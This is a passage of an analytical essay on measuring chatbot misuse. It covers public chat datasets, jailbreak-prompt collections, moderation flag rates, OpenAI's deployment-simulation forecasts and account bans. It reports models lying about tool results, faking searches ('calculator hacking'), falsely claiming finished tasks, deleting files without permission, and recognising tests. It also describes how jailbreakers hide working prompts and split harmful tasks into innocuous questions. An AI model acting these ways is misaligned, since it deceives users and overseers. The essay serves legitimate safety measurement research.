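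WildChat's free service appealed to people who could not or would not pay, and to programmers who already used Hugging Face. Another attraction, according to Mireshghallah and colleagues, was that users could hide disallowed activity from OpenAI and avoid a ban, because their requests went through WildChat. They suspect that this increases the share of erotica and jailbreaks in the collection, but nobody has asked users why they chose the service.

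A small share of addresses produced a large part of the data. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) set aside 3,099 addresses that looked shared or had an extreme number of conversations. These made up 0.17% of the addresses in the public release but 21% of its conversations. Some probably belonged to offices or universities, and others ran programs that sent the same template repeatedly.

Heavy users skew the data most in fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from the first WildChat release. They found that over a third involved stories, role-play, fan fiction or erotica, and that heavy users dominated. One person returned in more than 30 conversations to variations on the same story about a time-travelling news editor. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that story writing was the most common task in a simple random sample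 of WildChat. When they took only one conversation per IP address and dropped near-duplicates, requests for explanations came first. A sample of WildChat drawn by conversation will therefore contain a lot of fiction from a few people, and some of it will look like misuse.

Hicke and Tomlinson also compared WildChat with an ordinary consumer product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They took the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled Copilot users in 2024 and used a language model to sort both sets by subject and purpose. The table shows some subjects for people active on ten days or fewer.

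| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The mix of subjects in WildChat as a whole was closest to that of Copilot's most active users. It differed from theirs by 0.19 and from that of the least active users by 0.28, on a measure where zero means the mixes are identical. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat "does not represent typical user–AI interactions".

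That seems right for everyday use, although Copilot is not a neutral basis for comparison because it was part of a search engine, and about half or more of its conversations were simple factual lookups. The comparison also provides no direct evidence about misuse, which Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure. The number of conversations they started with matches the public release of WildChat, from which toxic conversations had already been removed.

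That release, *WildChat-4.8M*, contains 3,199,860 conversations. The full version contains 4,743,336, so the toxicity filter removed about a third. The share is so large partly because the filter removed a conversation if either of two classifiers flagged a message from the user or the model. The card for *WildChat 4.8M Full* recommends the filtered version for most purposes, and researchers have to accept conditions before downloading the full one. Even the full version leaves out every conversation that the classifier flagged as sexual content about minors. There are good reasons for that, but it means nobody can use WildChat to study one of the gravest kinds of misuse.

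A researcher who looks for misuse in the public version will find only what both classifiers missed. The filter has removed most blunt requests, but scam letters that read like ordinary letters may well remain.

### Whether being watched changes behaviour

People who know that researchers are recording them may behave differently, which social scientists call the observer effect. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that this effect is present in WildChat, because its users know in advance that others will read their conversations. They instead recruited 300 people who used their right of access under European data protection law to get their whole ChatGPT history and then donated it. The donors had typed most of their prompts with no study in mind.

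Karnam and colleagues compared the donors with 300 of WildChat's regular users. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 turns, against 2.6 for the WildChat users, and lasted 16.6 hours from first message to last, against 0.4. ChatGPT saves conversations so that people can come back to them days later, which would lengthen them whether or not being watched has an effect.

Donation also has a selection problem. Karnam and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for money, and accepted only those with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. They paid $5 for the conversations, and someone whose history contained evidence of fraud would have good reason not to sell it at that price.

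WildChat's users consented to publication, yet OpenAI's classifier flagged a larger share of user messages there than in ShareGPT, ShareChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. The most likely explanation is that users cared more about being identified than about being read. Someone who asks for erotica without an account risks very little, while a scammer who pastes in a real victim's letters gives the police something to search for. Consent to publication therefore probably deters scammers much more than people who want erotica. If so, being observed changes the mix of misuse at least as much as the amount.

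### Jailbreak prompts posted online

Some researchers collect prompts from places where people share jailbreaks, rather than from ordinary conversations. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds from 14 sources, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They classed 1,405 as jailbreak prompts: 425 from Reddit, 469 from Discord, 509 from websites and two from existing datasets.

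Shen and colleagues relied heavily on users' own labels. On the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, for instance, they collected only posts with a jailbreak tag or a similar one. On Discord, where people join separate servers by invitation, they searched a public directory for servers about ChatGPT, looked at the 20 largest, and used six. This method excluded unlisted servers, and the researchers did not search criminal forums.

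The people who post jailbreak prompts are mostly amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. Their motive seems to have been partly social, since users commented on one another's prompts and discussed whether they still worked. Someone who wants to keep using a working method has a reason not to post it, because the provider can read and block a public prompt.

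Shen and colleagues found signs that users try to keep some prompts off public platforms. One family of prompts took 142 days to travel from Discord to Reddit, and in the discussion users asked others not to share the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The researchers could measure this delay because the prompts eventually leaked. Their data do not include prompts that never leaked from unlisted servers.

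This route also collects only part of a misuse attempt. A posted jailbreak prompt is usually a wrapper into which readers insert their own request, and the forum doesn't show what they went on to request. To test models, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the requests, 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of forbidden use, and combined them with 55 of the collected prompts. Repeating each combination five times gave 107,250 test items. The researchers therefore determined the mix of harms in this test set, and they left out child sexual abuse altogether.

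### What the moderation classifier flagged

The WildChat paper applied OpenAI's moderation classifier to the user messages in its own collection and in two others. Yan and colleagues later did the same for ShareChat.

| Collection | How conversations got in | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Users posted them on a public site | 0.16% |
| ShareChat | Users created a link and a web archive saved it | 2.9% |
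| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors tried out models on a comparison site | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users accepted publication in return for free access | 6.05% |

The highest rate of harmful-looking messages is 38 times the lowest, although all the collections record real people talking to chatbots and the three older ones overlap in the models they cover. A developer estimating how much of a chatbot's traffic looks harmful could get an answer anywhere from about one message in 600 to about one in 17, depending on the collection.

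Some of the spread comes from the measurements. The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is based on only 1,000 examples, so its margin of error is about one percentage point either way. It agrees fairly well with a larger count by Zeng and colleagues, who used the labels supplied with the collection and found that 3.65% of about 1.5 million English user messages were flagged.

The collections also differ in date, from ChatGPT's first months for ShareGPT to late 2025 for ShareChat, and in language, which may matter if the classifier works better in some languages than in others. OpenAI has changed the classifier too, so two studies that use different versions can disagree about the same messages. Zheng and colleagues put together about 110 messages, most of them harmful, that one version had not flagged. The next version did better, but still scored only 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

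The gap between ShareGPT and ShareChat is the hardest to explain, because users chose to share the conversations in both. ShareChat's extra platforms don't explain it, since the rate for ChatGPT alone in ShareChat was 2.8%. Perhaps people are more careful on a public gallery than with a link, or perhaps the newer classifier catches more. Either way, knowing that users chose to share their conversations is not enough to predict how much misuse a collection will contain.

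A flag also means something narrower than misuse. In WildChat, 88.5% of the flagged user messages were sexual. Most requests for erotica at that time broke OpenAI's rules, but few of them hurt anybody. Without the sexual messages, WildChat's rate falls from 6.05% to about 0.7%. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, using figures from Zeng and colleagues, the rate falls from 3.65% to about 1.1%. WildChat's higher overall rate therefore comes entirely from sexual content, and its rate for everything else may be lower than LMSYS-Chat-1M's, although the versions of the classifier differ. The categories that Zheng and colleagues report are sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. They don't include fraud or malware, so a scam letter doesn't count toward any of these rates unless it also contains something like harassment.

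Repetition also inflates the counts. One copied prompt appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from 211 users. If the classifier flagged every copy, a random draw of 2,000 flagged messages would contain about 50 of them. Zeng and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for phrases typical of jailbreaks and got 6,403 hits but only 2,199 different texts. Removing duplicates is sensible in a test set, but the set then represents how many different prompts people have sent rather than how often they send each one.

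### From the observed share to the true share

The formula for the mix of recorded crime also works for public collections, with misuse as one type of conversation and everything else as the other. Let p be the share of all chatbot conversations in some period that are misuse, s₁ the chance that a misuse conversation enters a collection, and s₀ the chance for any other conversation. The share of misuse in the collection, q, is then

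q = p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 of 100,000 conversations are misuse and that 1% of the other 98,000, or 980, enter the collection. If misuse conversations are one-tenth as likely to enter as the others, two get in and make up 0.2% of the collection (2/982). If they are three times as likely, 60 get in and make up 5.8% (60/1,040). These shares happen to be close to the figures for ShareGPT and WildChat, so two collections could differ as much as those do even if they drew on the same behaviour.

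Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by s₀ shows that only the ratio s₁/s₀ matters. Call it ρ. In terms of odds, the relation becomes

q/(1 − q) = ρ × p/(1 − p).

Someone who has only the collection knows q but not p or ρ. With one equation and two unknowns, every value of p between 0 and 1 fits the data for some value of ρ. The next table shows the true share, p, for three guesses about ρ, assuming that the flagged messages are the misuse.

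| Collection | Observed | True share if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 1 | If ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 24% | 3.08% | 1.0% |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 39% | 6.05% | 2.1% |

Comparing the three collections doesn't establish the true share of misuse, even if we assume they all drew on the same population. A true share of 1.6% would explain their observed shares if ρ were about 0.1 for ShareGPT, 2 for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 4 for WildChat. A true share of 10% would explain them equally well if the values were about 0.014, 0.29 and 0.58. WildChat overstates misuse in the first case and understates it in the second. Under this assumption, the data determine only the ratios between the values of ρ, with WildChat's about 40 times ShareGPT's.

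Estimating ρ requires information from outside the collection. For share links, the provider has this information because it holds both the conversations that users shared and the ones they didn't. It could run the same classifier over a sample of each and compare the odds of misuse. Nobody has published such a comparison for any of these collections.

The same formula covers filters, because s₁ is the chance that a message enters the collection multiplied by the chance that it remains there until release. The public version of WildChat leaves out messages that the classifiers flag, so for those messages the second chance is zero, and q is zero whatever p is.

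Even a known average ρ for all misuse would give the wrong mix, because erotica probably enters WildChat easily and romance fraud hardly ever.

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that reweighting a collection to match the topics of ordinary traffic would be enough to make it representative. Suh and Chang trained a program to guess which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's words and after removing telltale marks such as name placeholders. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

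Suh and Chang then picked subsets of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT that matched in pairs on topic, what users were trying to do, how they followed up, and length. The program could still tell the two members of a pair apart 75% to 83% of the time, only 3 to 6 percentage points worse than before matching. The users of these collections differ in ways that the usual categories miss, and researchers can't use weighting to correct for differences they haven't identified. Suh and Chang did not look at misuse separately, but there is no obvious reason it would be an exception.

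### Are real jailbreaks simple?

Creo and colleagues have drawn the largest claim about chatbot misuse from these collections. They pooled 2.2 million conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat, ShareGPT, a volunteer project called OpenAssistant, and two public events at the DEF CON hacker conference. They asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations.

Creo and colleagues applied twelve measures of complexity, including vocabulary variety, reading difficulty, compressibility and how well a language model can predict the text, to about 104,000 of the conversations. Of 36 comparisons between successful jailbreaks, failed ones and ordinary conversations, 33 showed a negligible difference. The largest difference was in length. A message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time. Complexity also hardly changed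 over time. The researchers conclude that users are stuck at a certain level, that there is a practical limit to the jailbreaks people invent, and that talk of an escalating arms race is exaggerated.

They identified jailbreaks by toxicity score and ignored intent. A conversation counted as an attempt if the user's side scored above a threshold, and as a success if the model's side did too. So a crude request for erotica counts as a jailbreak even when the user tried no trick, while a carefully disguised request in polite language counts as ordinary. Zeng and colleagues found that messages which try to override a model's instructions often contain nothing toxic, so a content classifier cannot detect them. The "ordinary" group must therefore include some real jailbreaks, and the "jailbreak" group many plain requests, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

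Shen and colleagues, who started from prompts that users themselves had called jailbreaks, did find that these were clearly longer, at about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. They also grew longer over the year. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, but their results depend on where the researchers looked, since one measured prompts that people posted for others to use and the other measured whatever people typed.

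Complex wording is also a poor measure of a user's skill, because someone can split a harmful task into a dozen harmless-looking questions, each of which would score as simple.

Everyone in these collections agreed to publication, posted the conversation, or took part in a public event. Creo and colleagues read a sample of the conversations from the DEF CON events and ShareGPT, and found that most were general-knowledge questions or attempts to try out the system. This was so even though the DEF CON participants came to attack models and might be expected to resemble serious misusers more than the rest do. The users who asked others on Discord to keep a prompt quiet had a method they thought worth protecting, and people like them are the least likely to appear in a public collection.

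The finding is believable for people who make crude requests in the open, most of whom do not try anything elaborate, but there is little support for treating it as a limit on what misusers in general can do. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated jailbreaks could exist and that their data reflect only what these users tried during the study period. Studying people who hide what they do would require conversations that nobody agreed to publish, and for the big commercial chatbots, only the providers have those.

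## Whether sampled conversations predict how deployed models behave

OpenAI draws on its users' private conversations to test new models and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports it issues with its models. In 2026 its researchers also compared forecasts made from such conversations with how the models behaved after release. This comparison is the best direct evidence that observed prompts can predict something about real use.

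### Challenging and representative prompts

OpenAI builds its "challenging" test from conversations people have with the live product, choosing cases that its earlier models handled badly. The score is the share of responses that stay within OpenAI's content rules. For its "representative" test, OpenAI takes a broad sample of recent conversations, whether or not anything went wrong in them. The new model rewrites the last reply in each one. Another language model labels the new replies, and OpenAI reports the share that break the rules.

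OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports harassment results for both challenging and representative prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the challenging prompts, so it failed on 17.8% of them. OpenAI estimated from the representative prompts that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially break the same policy. Both figures come from real users' prompts, but the first is more than 300 times the second. OpenAI warns that error rates on the challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. The 0.056% is an average over all requests, most of them harmless. It also doesn't account for the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects a lower rate in the live product.

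A test made of past failures also leaves out requests that cause trouble only for the new model, because a prompt qualifies only if an older model handled it badly. A new model can therefore score better on this test but do worse on representative prompts. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.948 on challenging sexual prompts, up from 0.944 for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI forecast from representative prompts that disallowed sexual replies would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns.

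The July card also shows how much the absolute figures depend on the procedure. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from its April forecast of 56 for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI ran both models through its new procedure, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in the measurement or the sampled traffic.

More recent cards report less about representative ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again reports tests on challenging prompts, but its chapters on model safety and alignment include no forecast for ChatGPT traffic. It does include a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Two October publications from OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also list challenging prompts but no representative ones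 among their model-safety tests.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method behind the representative test "deployment simulation". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explained the method in June 2026 and tested it on four releases of the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, it works like this:

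1. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the live product as the researchers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
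4. Graders label each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
5. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with a violent crime. The other nine cover faults such as inventing a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

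Williams and colleagues mostly measure error as the larger of p̂/p and p/p̂, where p̂ is the forecast and p is the real rate. If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

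| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast from simulation | Forecast from challenging prompts | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
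| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

Challenging prompts don't give a rate directly, so the researchers fitted a line to the scores and real rates of three earlier models and extended it to GPT-5.4. Three points are not many for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 got a perfect score on non-violent wrongdoing, which produced a forecast of 0.7, about a sixteenth of the real rate.

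### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with challenging prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across the three model changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, giving 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

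Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. All four models had perfect scores on that part of the test, so it predicted no change, and the researchers counted a miss each time. The real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and then to 4.6. Counting these as misses is fair, since a test that every model passes can't register a change. But all three come from one defect in one category. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the challenging prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

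An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but for GPT-5.4 it was not. By their statistical score, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of those.

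The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. The simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 of "fabricated facts", in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The real rate was 322, and the previous model's was 268. Without that category, the average would favour the simulation. But it would be just as reasonable to exclude "lying about tools", where the simulation predicted a threefold rise almost exactly, and that would make the simulation look worse than it does now.

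The previous model's rates also come from a random sample of real conversations, so this result doesn't really count against sampled traffic. On the nine categories that all three methods cover, reusing those rates as predictions would have improved on the challenging prompts by nearly as much as the simulation did. For disallowed content in this one release, most of the advantage seems to come from using ordinary traffic, and little from having the new model rewrite the replies. The rewriting matters more when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

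The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have given an error of about threefold. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated product and the real one, and say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

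OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them before seeing the results. According to the paper's appendix, the team filed two sets. The first, filed on March 6 before the release, did not beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, still without having looked at the outcomes. These did beat the challenging prompts by a significant margin (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in its data, and correcting them raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and say that the final comparison should not count as confirmatory.

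The evidence that simulation estimates rates better than challenging prompts do is therefore modest, but the evidence that it usually gets the order of magnitude right is stronger. Across 60 pairs of category and release, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve, because sexual content is far more common than extremism in every model's traffic.

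Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely take them for tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, and it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For several standard evaluations, it labelled 99% or more as tests.

The advantage may be smaller when a model works with tools. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time in the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several different models produced the original traffic, so the two rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI puts more weight on another test, in which a judge saw a real and a simulated run side by side and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time.

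All these results come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison with private data. OpenAI has also had trouble repeating it, and acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that by July it had changed its procedure too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 card's forecasts against what happened. It did have GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic, and for disallowed content the simulated rates were typically within 1.2-fold of the real ones. This checks how realistic the simulation is, but doesn't test a forecast.

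### The same test with WildChat

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its logs, but they can download WildChat, a collection of conversations whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. To test whether WildChat could replace private data, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Forecasts from WildChat had a mean error of 2.44-fold against real ChatGPT rates, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

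*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion blog post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), covers 19 categories and a larger set of five models, including the older o3 and GPT-5. Across these models, 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models on each behaviour, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. This is a stricter test than comparing all rates together, because a behaviour that is common in every model can't improve the result. The mean rank correlation was 0.57, which is clearly better than chance but leaves plenty of room for mistakes about particular models.

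Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for six behaviours tied to tool use or long tasks, such as misstating what a tool returned. The errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This figure probably exaggerates the typical gap, because Sheahan and Carroll give it as a raw ratio, and such ratios can become enormous when one of the rates is close to zero. The errors were larger because WildChat contains few situations where these behaviours could occur. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, about two-thirds of the sampled ones had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

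WildChat's users have little in common with those of an ordinary chatbot, but its conversations still help predict faults in deployed models, probably because many of the tracked faults can occur in almost any conversation. A model that hides its uncertainty will do so when answering questions about history as well as tax, so the exact mix of topics matters little. Misuse depends much more on who is asking, so success at predicting concealed uncertainty is weak evidence that WildChat could also predict whether a model would help with fraud. Sheahan and Carroll also don't say whether they used the public release, from which a filter had removed conversations with toxic content. If they did, their sample lacked many of the prompts most likely to produce disallowed replies.

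Sheahan and Carroll also tried the method on other companies' models. Fifteen models from four developers answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything in each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Answers to ordinary prompts may reveal something about how a model behaves in extreme situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as careless answers. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, since common faults can easily dominate an overall score. If it is right, the agreement is no evidence about rare and severe harm.

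### Does sampled traffic show the real risk?

These results suggest an argument for observed prompts that goes well beyond what Williams and colleagues claim. If a developer samples its own traffic and finds that a new model rarely gives harmful replies, then the model will do little harm in use. The argument needs four premises:

1. The sample is random.
2. Future traffic will resemble past traffic.
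3. The grader recognises harm when it occurs.
4. The traffic left out of the sample resembles the traffic in it.

Random sampling is the easiest premise to defend, because the researchers drew uniformly from the messages that were eligible. What remains is a problem of sample size. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that a sample of n conversations contains at least one is

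1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive. With 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000, assuming the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times. The only real case supporting that assumption is calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release. Help with a pathogen could easily be rarer than either limit. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as Neyman's approach allows.

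Some direct evidence suggests that future traffic resembles past traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from GPT-5.2's users and from its own users in the same simulated setting, so that any difference came from the prompts. They estimate that if the simulation had copied the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For the median category, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods. The researchers suspect that using only the most recent conversations would reduce the error.

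Those comparisons involve models from one series, released within months of each other. They provide little evidence about what happens when a model gains a new ability and attracts people who want to abuse it. If a new version is the first that can hold a convincing phone call, conversations sampled before its release will contain few requests for fraudulent calls.

Replayed users also can't react to the new model. Suppose the old model helped 50 scammers on their first attempt, and the new one refuses all 50 requests. The simulation records no failures. After release, the scammers reword their requests and 20 of them get help, but the old logs contain none of these rewordings because nobody had needed them. A stricter model can therefore look safer in simulation than it turns out to be. The simulation can also undercount harm from a more compliant model. If the old model refused and the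 user gave up, the log ends there, so the simulation counts one harmful reply from the new model and misses everything the user would have asked for next.

Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. The 2.5-fold figure also reflects some user adaptation, because GPT-5.4's users had been responding to GPT-5.4. Adaptation therefore seems to have little effect for ordinary faults and similar models. It would matter most for determined misusers after a sharp change in what the model refuses, but they are too few to change overall rates much.

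The premise about graders is harder to test, because the researchers use the same graders before and after release. Let p be the true share of harmful replies, c the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

m = c·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose 100 replies in 100,000 are harmful, and the grader catches 20 of them with no false alarms. The forecast and the rate measured after release will both be 20 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect even though it misses four-fifths of the harmful replies. Agreement between the two rates shows only that the grading was consistent.

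Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but the cards report some grader mistakes. When GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on challenging hate prompts, OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. In July, after OpenAI had merged hate and harassment into one category, the same model scored 1.000 on the combined category. OpenAI notes that its rules, graders and datasets change, and that labels for rare behaviours may be imprecise.

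False alarms like these are easier to find than missed harm, because a reviewer can read every flagged reply, while missed harm is scattered among hundreds of thousands of replies that look fine. In the study, each grader labels only the last reply in a conversation, and a scam message that reads like an ordinary letter would probably pass. To detect some categories of misbehaviour, the grader must also read the model's reasoning, which works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

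### The conversations that the study left out

The premise about excluded traffic has the least support. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out:

- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT setting that a user can choose for a single conversation
- conversations with file attachments
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
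- the API, through which other companies' software calls the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- OpenAI employees' own use

There were good reasons for these exclusions. OpenAI had promised some of the excluded users not to use their data, and its software couldn't yet process attachments. Williams and colleagues state that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic. But a careful misuser would choose several of the excluded kinds of use. Someone who plans a fraud can turn off data sharing or open a Temporary Chat for free. Anyone running thousands of fake dating profiles would normally connect software to the API rather than type into a chat window. A forger may want to upload the document he is copying.

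The study also covered only "Thinking" models, which reason at some length before they answer. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of usage. The study may therefore have left out most of ChatGPT's traffic even before its other exclusions.

To see what the gap could do, let e be the share of all traffic that the sample excludes, r_in the rate of harmful replies in the included part, and r_out the rate in the rest. The overall rate is

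r = (1 − e)·r_in + e·r_out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the sample excludes 30% of traffic and the included part has 10 harmful replies per 100,000. If the excluded part has the same rate, the overall rate is also 10. If its rate is five times as high, the overall rate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22, more than double the estimate. Williams and colleagues report neither the share of traffic excluded nor the rate of harmful replies in it, so we can't tell from their data which case applies.

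Checking the forecasts after release doesn't show whether they hold for the excluded traffic either, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the later data. A forecast could be accurate for ordinary ChatGPT conversations even if all serious fraud happened through the API.

OpenAI has simulated one of the excluded kinds of traffic, its own employees' work with Codex. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 of these coding sessions, with a second language model simulating the tools so that an unreleased model couldn't damage live systems. Employees doing their jobs are very different from anonymous misusers. The monitors also looked for actions the model took against its user's wishes, such as deleting files without permission.

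### Misbehaviour by the model and misuse by its users

What the study predicts is how often a model gives a bad reply, not how often people try to misuse it. For disallowed content that a user asks for, the two are connected by

r_k = a_k × f_k,

where r_k is the share of turns in which the model gives harmful help of kind k, a_k is the share in which a user asks for it, and f_k is the model's failure rate on those requests. The simulation estimates only the product. GPT-5.5's forecast of 56 harassing replies per 100,000 turns would fit about 315 requests if the model failed on 17.8% of them, as it did on challenging prompts. It would equally fit 5,600 requests if the model failed on only 1%. A developer who wants to know what users will encounter may not need to separate the two, but anyone who wants to know how much misuse there is does.

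Nine of the 20 categories involve no misuse by the user. For example, a model can lie about its tools to someone who asked for a train timetable. The forecasts also don't count refused requests, so they would not show a rise in attempted fraud if the model kept refusing. OpenAI could estimate a_k for the sampled traffic by grading the users' messages as well as the model's replies, but Williams and colleagues do not report this estimate.

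## What providers detect, ban and publish

Providers publish some counts of misuse itself, most often the number of accounts they ban. A ban is the closest AI equivalent of an entry in police records, because it means the provider, through its staff or software, noticed an account and decided that it had broken the rules.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers breaches of the company's usage policy, terms of service and rules about which countries it serves. Someone who signed up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve therefore counts the same as someone who wrote ransomware. The total also counts accounts rather than people, and one spammer can open thousands of accounts.

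Some of the bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, because a wrongly banned customer has more reason to appeal than a spammer with spare accounts.

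### More bans can mean less misuse

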